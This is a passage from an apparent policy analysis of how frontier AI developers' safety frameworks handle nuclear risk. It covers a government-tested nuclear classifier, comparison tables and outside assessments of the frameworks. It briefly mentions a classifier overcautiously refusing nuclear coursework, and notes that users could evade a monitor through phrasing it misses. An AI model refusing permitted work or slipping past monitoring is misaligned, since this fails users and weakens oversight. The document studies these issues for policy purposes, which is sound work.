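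Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

This work is only partial evidence that nuclear risk meets OpenAI's condition. The NNSA's experts studied what Claude could do, but the classifier scores concern what users ask. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The testing was also slow for the industry, since the pilot was scheduled to still be examining Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months after the model's release. OpenAI wants automated tests because it releases models often, so classified testing would fit better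 as a deep dive on selected models.

The classifier shows that a company can build and test a safeguard without first measuring the dangerous capability. OpenAI's refusal tests work similarly, because a tester can judge whether a model refused a question without knowing the secret answer. Such safeguards are the strongest reason to doubt that a company can do nothing about a capability it cannot test. An overcautious system could refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, but the classifier's results suggest that this problem can be small.

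Cooperation with a government can also break down for reasons unrelated to the risk. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, among the places where Claude was available. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. If a company tracks only what it can measure, losing access to government testers could lead it to stop tracking a risk that hasn't decreased.

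### How each developer treats nuclear risk

| Developer | Status of nuclear and radiological risk | Threshold a nuclear finding could meet | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Research Category | None | Classified information and physical barriers |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Within CBRN | None specific to it | Legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Within CBRN | One critical and one tracked level | None specific to it |
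| Meta | Emerging risk | None | Materials are the main obstacle; evaluation methods are immature |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Within CBRN | CBRN thresholds | Could help people with modest resources cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Not listed | None | None |
| Amazon | Within CBRN | One CBRN threshold | None specific to it |
| Microsoft | Within CBRN | High and critical ratings | None specific to it |
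| xAI | Within CBRN | Tiers without published figures | Analysis that followed the EU Code |
| NVIDIA | Within CBRN | None | Not in METR's comparison |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Not listed | None | Not in METR's comparison |

A lack of tests does not easily explain why Anthropic removed nuclear risk, since it had access to classified ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Trump's order is also unlikely to be the reason, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect later that month, three days before Axios reported the order. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare in the past, which would lower the priority of nuclear terrorism, but the company has not said that this was why it dropped the risk.

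Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions weapons development, so it could still cover nuclear weapons. For now, the company tests only AI research under that threshold, partly because AI research is easier to assess. Measurability therefore still affects what Anthropic tests, though it no longer determines which risks the company lists.

Keeping nuclear risk within CBRN avoids the question of whether it would qualify on its own. It also means a dangerous nuclear result could trigger safeguards at Google DeepMind, Amazon or Microsoft without any change to their frameworks. Google DeepMind's lower CBRN level, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, seems well suited to radiological weapons. OpenAI's main list has no such level.

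A shared CBRN label can hide a lack of testing. A company could rate a model's CBRN risk as low after testing only its biology skills, which are weak evidence of its knowledge of nuclear engineering. The obvious remedy is to publish separate findings for nuclear questions, as Google DeepMind has done. OpenAI's separate category at least makes clear that its biological ratings do not cover nuclear risk.

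### Covering a risk before the tests are ready

One alternative to OpenAI's measurability condition is to cover a large risk at once and label its threshold provisional, as Google DeepMind does with manipulation. For nuclear risk, OpenAI could describe in words what level of help would be dangerous, use open tests to clear weaker models, and consult government experts about any model that scored too high to be cleared. It could publish a rating of "undetermined" when the evidence supported nothing more definite, rather than give false reassurance with "below High".

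This might now require relatively little extra work from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra already needs strict security because of its cyber and biological ratings, and OpenAI already trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. OpenAI would mainly have to test and document the nuclear safeguards. It would have more to do for a model that had not reached High in any other category.

Another approach is to ask developers to argue that a model is safe, without fixing the tests in advance. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case for each threshold, using whatever evidence is available. This approach can cover risks that have no standard test, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate. Without them, a company could list a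 nuclear threshold and accept its own weak argument that its model is below it.

A company can also rely on monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers for many manipulation risks. Monitoring could help with nuclear weapons too, even though a detonation is immediate and irreversible, because building a weapon takes time and someone seeking help from a model might have many conversations before getting anywhere. If a classifier checked a random 10% of conversations and caught 94.8% of the harmful ones in that sample, someone who had 20 harmful conversations would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once. The chance would be much lower if that person found a way of phrasing questions that the classifier consistently missed.

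Anthropic initially ran its nuclear classifier on only some of Claude's traffic. Even complete monitoring would cover only people who use the company's own service. A government that stole a model's weights could run the model in private, and governments are also the most likely to have fissile material. Monitoring therefore works best against small groups, which face the greatest physical barriers to building a weapon, and offers little protection against a state that has already overcome those barriers.

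## How outside analysts judged the coverage of risks

Outside analysts judge developers' lists of risks in different ways. Some compare a list with a set of risks that they think every developer should include. Others check whether the company explained its omissions or has a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Analysts also disagree on whether a risk counts as covered when a developer lists it for research but sets no threshold for it, as OpenAI does with nuclear weapons.

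The most neutral comparison is METR's, published in December 2025. It divides the twelve frameworks into nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, and quotes the relevant passages without grading them. None of the nine covers how a company chose its risks. METR lists each framework's threat models and separates the three most common (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) from those that only some companies evaluate, such as persuasion. It compares the companies only with one another, so it can show that a company's list is unusual but not whether the list is adequate.

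Even listing the risks a framework covers involves judgement. METR lists cyber operations as covered by Anthropic, which was only investigating them at the time. But it leaves out OpenAI's Research Categories, which had a similar status.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would have reached 51%.

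These totals reveal little about the choice of risks, because SaferAI gives it little weight. Coverage of known risks makes up 5% of the overall score, the justification of exclusions another 5%, and the search for unknown risks another 5%. A further 10% goes to risk modelling, which means working out how a risk could turn into actual harm. Together these four make up the score for risk identification:

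| Company | Known risks covered | Exclusions justified | Search for unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 15% | 17% |
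| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% |

SaferAI checks whether frameworks cover four risk domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind, the only company to cover all four, scored 75%. OpenAI got the same score without covering manipulation, partly because it divides autonomy into several more specific risks. Stelling and colleagues call these "tracked subcategories", but OpenAI puts them on its research list, so a company can apparently earn credit for naming a risk even if it has promised to do very little about it.

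The scores for exclusions are lower. OpenAI and Meta both publish tests for including a risk, but SaferAI faults them for not explaining how the risks they left out fail those tests. Cohere rejects nuclear and radiological risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it says studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This reason is close to OpenAI's condition that a risk be measurable, and it is more than most companies offer, yet Cohere scored only 10%. SaferAI may have thought the reason weak, or may have marked Cohere down for other risks it omits without explanation.

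No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. Amazon scored highest because it indicates that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, may reveal new risks. Stelling and colleagues think the gap matters because models with unprecedented abilities may bring dangers nobody anticipated. They also note that OpenAI once had a workstream on unknown risks, and admitted in its first framework that its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

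Meta's zero is partly due to how SaferAI arranged its criteria. Meta scored 50% for its workshops and threat-modelling exercises on new risks, and 75% for having a way to add what it finds to its assessments. But SaferAI put both criteria under monitoring after release, which counts towards the score for risk treatment.

### Google DeepMind under different methods

How a framework ranks depends heavily on the method used to assess it. Google DeepMind's would tie for first if checked against SaferAI's four domains. If judged only on whether the company had justified its exclusions, it would rank well behind OpenAI's and level with Meta's and Cohere's. It scored zero on the search for unknown risks.

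SaferAI averages the scores for coverage and exclusions, which gives Google DeepMind 42.5%. It then gives that average a weight of 40%, the search for unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%:

- Google DeepMind: 0.4 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 13 = 22.2%
- Meta: 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41 = 23.4%

SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind on identifying risks, although Meta's framework then covered only two domains. Meta made up the difference by publishing concrete threat scenarios. If SaferAI had left out risk modelling and weighted the other three criteria equally, Google DeepMind would have scored 28% and Meta 12%.

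Both results are reasonable, but they measure different things. Coverage is useful for finding out which dangers a company will test for, and the modelling for judging whether the company understands those dangers. The combined score is not much use for either purpose.

The overall rankings also depend on method. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's decision to grade only what a company commits to in its framework. Other assessors also consider published research and the reports that accompany models. SaferAI's approach is fairer to companies that publish little else, but it can reward a company for promises it doesn't keep. It also measures only whether a commitment exists, without judging its quality.

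SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third overall. This doesn't show that G42's score is wrong, and SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score so readers can check it.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades.

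| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. They are also a poor guide to coverage, because risk identification is one of four indicators for safety frameworks and the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for it. In explaining their grades for the frameworks, the experts wrote mostly about weakened promises to pause, vague thresholds and the lack of independent oversight.

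Several of their comments concern the choice of risks. One expert found an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The complaint about missing discussion is too strong if it applies to every company, since OpenAI and Meta publish their tests for choosing risks and Anthropic published criteria in its February Risk Report. A fairer complaint is that companies don't show how they applied those criteria to the risks they left out. Two experts credited OpenAI with assessing the broadest range of risks. Others criticised Meta for not testing for manipulation and xAI for having no data on automated AI research.

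The experts worked from the institute's grading sheets, which treat the companies unevenly. The sheets describe two Anthropic documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, but only one from OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published its own regulatory document, with a longer list of risks, six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The sheets also describe Anthropic's weapons thresholds as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the company had removed the last two in February, a change that an expert relying on the sheets could easily have missed.

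An assessor who read only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would conclude that the company omits nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, while one who also read its compliance framework would find all four risks from the EU's Code. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control, with two tiers for each. The manipulation tiers are exploratory. At the lower tier, a model could help build the infrastructure for an influence campaign, and at the higher one it could adapt its techniques and run the campaign itself. OpenAI's regulatory document has no such tiers.

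SaferAI graded only Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework. Reading both now seems better, provided the assessor notes what each entry commits the company to. Anthropic uses a much lower threshold of harm in the compliance framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and applies it mainly to models it has released to outsiders.

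The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence, although the experts did their own grading. If both assessments find that companies explain their omissions badly, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the paper are best read as a record of the frameworks in late 2025.

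The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in its previous edition, from December 2025, that companies fell short of emerging standards, including the EU's Code, even on basic requirements such as transparent threat modelling. Since then, OpenAI's overall grade has fallen from C+ to C, and Anthropic's has stayed at C+.

### What OpenAI's framework allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed the framework using affordance theory rather than scoring it against good practice. Affordance theory studies how an object or a text makes some actions easier and others harder. For a safety framework, this means asking whether a passage demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. A promise that sounds firm may be only a request once the reader considers its exceptions.

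One outside analysis compared OpenAI's list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue drawn from many earlier classifications. It found that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks in its Preparedness Framework. The share is small largely because the catalogue includes discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to people's jobs, which OpenAI never meant to handle in that framework. Counting entries also treats every risk as equally important. The comparison is still useful for readers who might assume that a "preparedness framework" covers most of what could go wrong.

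Coggins and colleagues' conclusion about mitigation is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the catalogue of risks. They found that OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. On this reading, even putting a risk on the main list doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard against it.

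OpenAI's conduct with Astra is some evidence that it takes the framework more seriously than the text requires. But Coggins and colleagues were asking what the framework guarantees, and OpenAI's good conduct in one case doesn't guarantee that it will act well in the next. SaferAI similarly scored phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm commitments.

### Two revisions under review

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and found that Anthropic had added one risk, high-stakes sabotage, and separated novel from non-novel chemical and biological weapons. They also noted that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations without explaining why. They suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

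That guess is plausible, especially for cyber operations, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The reviewers also did not list the removal among their reasons for concern. They were more worried about the loss of the pause commitment and about Anthropic judging its own progress, and after some initial doubts they came to view the revision more positively.

Stelling and colleagues cite the same revision as an example of changing a framework openly, because Anthropic published a long explanation for dropping its commitment to pause. The example only partly fits, since the explanation did not cover the list of risks.

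In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, the reviewer welcomes the two Tracked Capability Levels because they bring significant but less than severe harms within the company's risk management. The reviewer recommends that other developers consider something similar. Such levels can broaden a framework without adding a domain or requiring the strictest safeguards for every harm.

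The reviewer also tentatively approves of Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to publish a separate compliance framework, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which each published one. With a single document, outsiders need to check only one list of risks, but the company can also face pressure to add risks because the law names them, whether or not its own analysis supports them. The review ends by briefly noting that the company could better justify the capability levels it has chosen. This understates what may be the framework's main weakness on scope, which is that the ranking behind its list of risks is unpublished.

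### Are the lists too narrow?

The main argument for a short list is that each domain takes a lot of work. A company has to build threat models, design tests, keep them up to date and develop safeguards, and Anthropic argues that it does this better for a few risks than for many. The argument for choosing extreme risks in particular is that it is hard to learn from mistakes with them. Stelling and colleagues themselves write that developers need to identify risks early because some harms could be irreversible or very large, which would leave little chance to improve after an accident. Other industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents.

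Companies, courts and regulators can respond to many other harms as they occur. The Future of Life Institute puts lawsuits over suicides and other documented incidents in a separate area, "current harms", so a company can lose marks for them even if its safety framework doesn't cover them.

However, one of the institute's experts called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A hypothetical case shows why this objection has some merit. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to the death of one in every 100,000 of them each year. Those 5,000 deaths would be enough to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI might still exclude the risk under its timing test, because the deaths would come one at a time and the company could change the chatbot after the first few. Excluding it is reasonable if the company notices the pattern and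 acts on it, but if it is slow to do either, people will have died from a risk that it never had to assess before release.

The argument for concentrating on a few risks therefore best supports reserving the most demanding measures, such as halting development, for those risks. It is a much weaker reason to do no testing at all for a large, slow harm. OpenAI, with its research list, and Google DeepMind, with its tracked levels, already give different risks different amounts of attention.

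### Unexplained omissions

Leaving omissions unexplained is harder to defend. A company that has considered a risk and decided to leave it out could give its reasons in a paragraph. The median score for exclusions was 10%, but OpenAI scored 50%, so a higher score was possible.

Stelling and colleagues offer a general defence of incomplete frameworks. AI risk management is younger than risk management in aviation or nuclear power, so low scores may be natural. A company may also use its framework mainly to develop its own thinking, and flexible wording then helps it adapt. They contrast this with another possible use, as a set of commitments that outsiders can check.

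An unexplained omission does little harm in an internal document, since staff can ask their colleagues about it, but it matters more when regulators, investors and the public depend on the document. California and the EU now base legal duties on these frameworks, so unexplained omissions are harder to defend than when the frameworks were entirely voluntary. Giving reasons would also help outsiders interpret later changes. If Anthropic had explained in 2025 why its policy covered nuclear weapons, and in 2026 why it no longer did, readers could tell whether the company had learned something or merely lowered its ambitions.

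### Companies as judges of their own criteria

Even when the criteria are clear, the company decides what counts as plausible or severe, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. SaferAI checked whether outside parties validate the companies' risk models. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored 25%, and Microsoft scored 10%. The other five scored 0%, including Google DeepMind, whose whole list of risks depends on its own analysis of paths to harm.

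According to GovAI, Anthropic replies that broad external review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI answers that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work with such reviewers, which would show demand for their services.

Neither side discusses the standard that outside reviewers would need for judging the choice of risks, and the existing assessors have not settled on one. SaferAI expects four domains, while Coggins and colleagues used a catalogue with many more. A more modest review could use the company's own criteria, so that reviewers would not first have to agree on a complete list of risks. For example, they could apply OpenAI's five tests to persuasion or nuclear weapons and publish where they disagreed with the company. They would need access to some of its confidential threat models.
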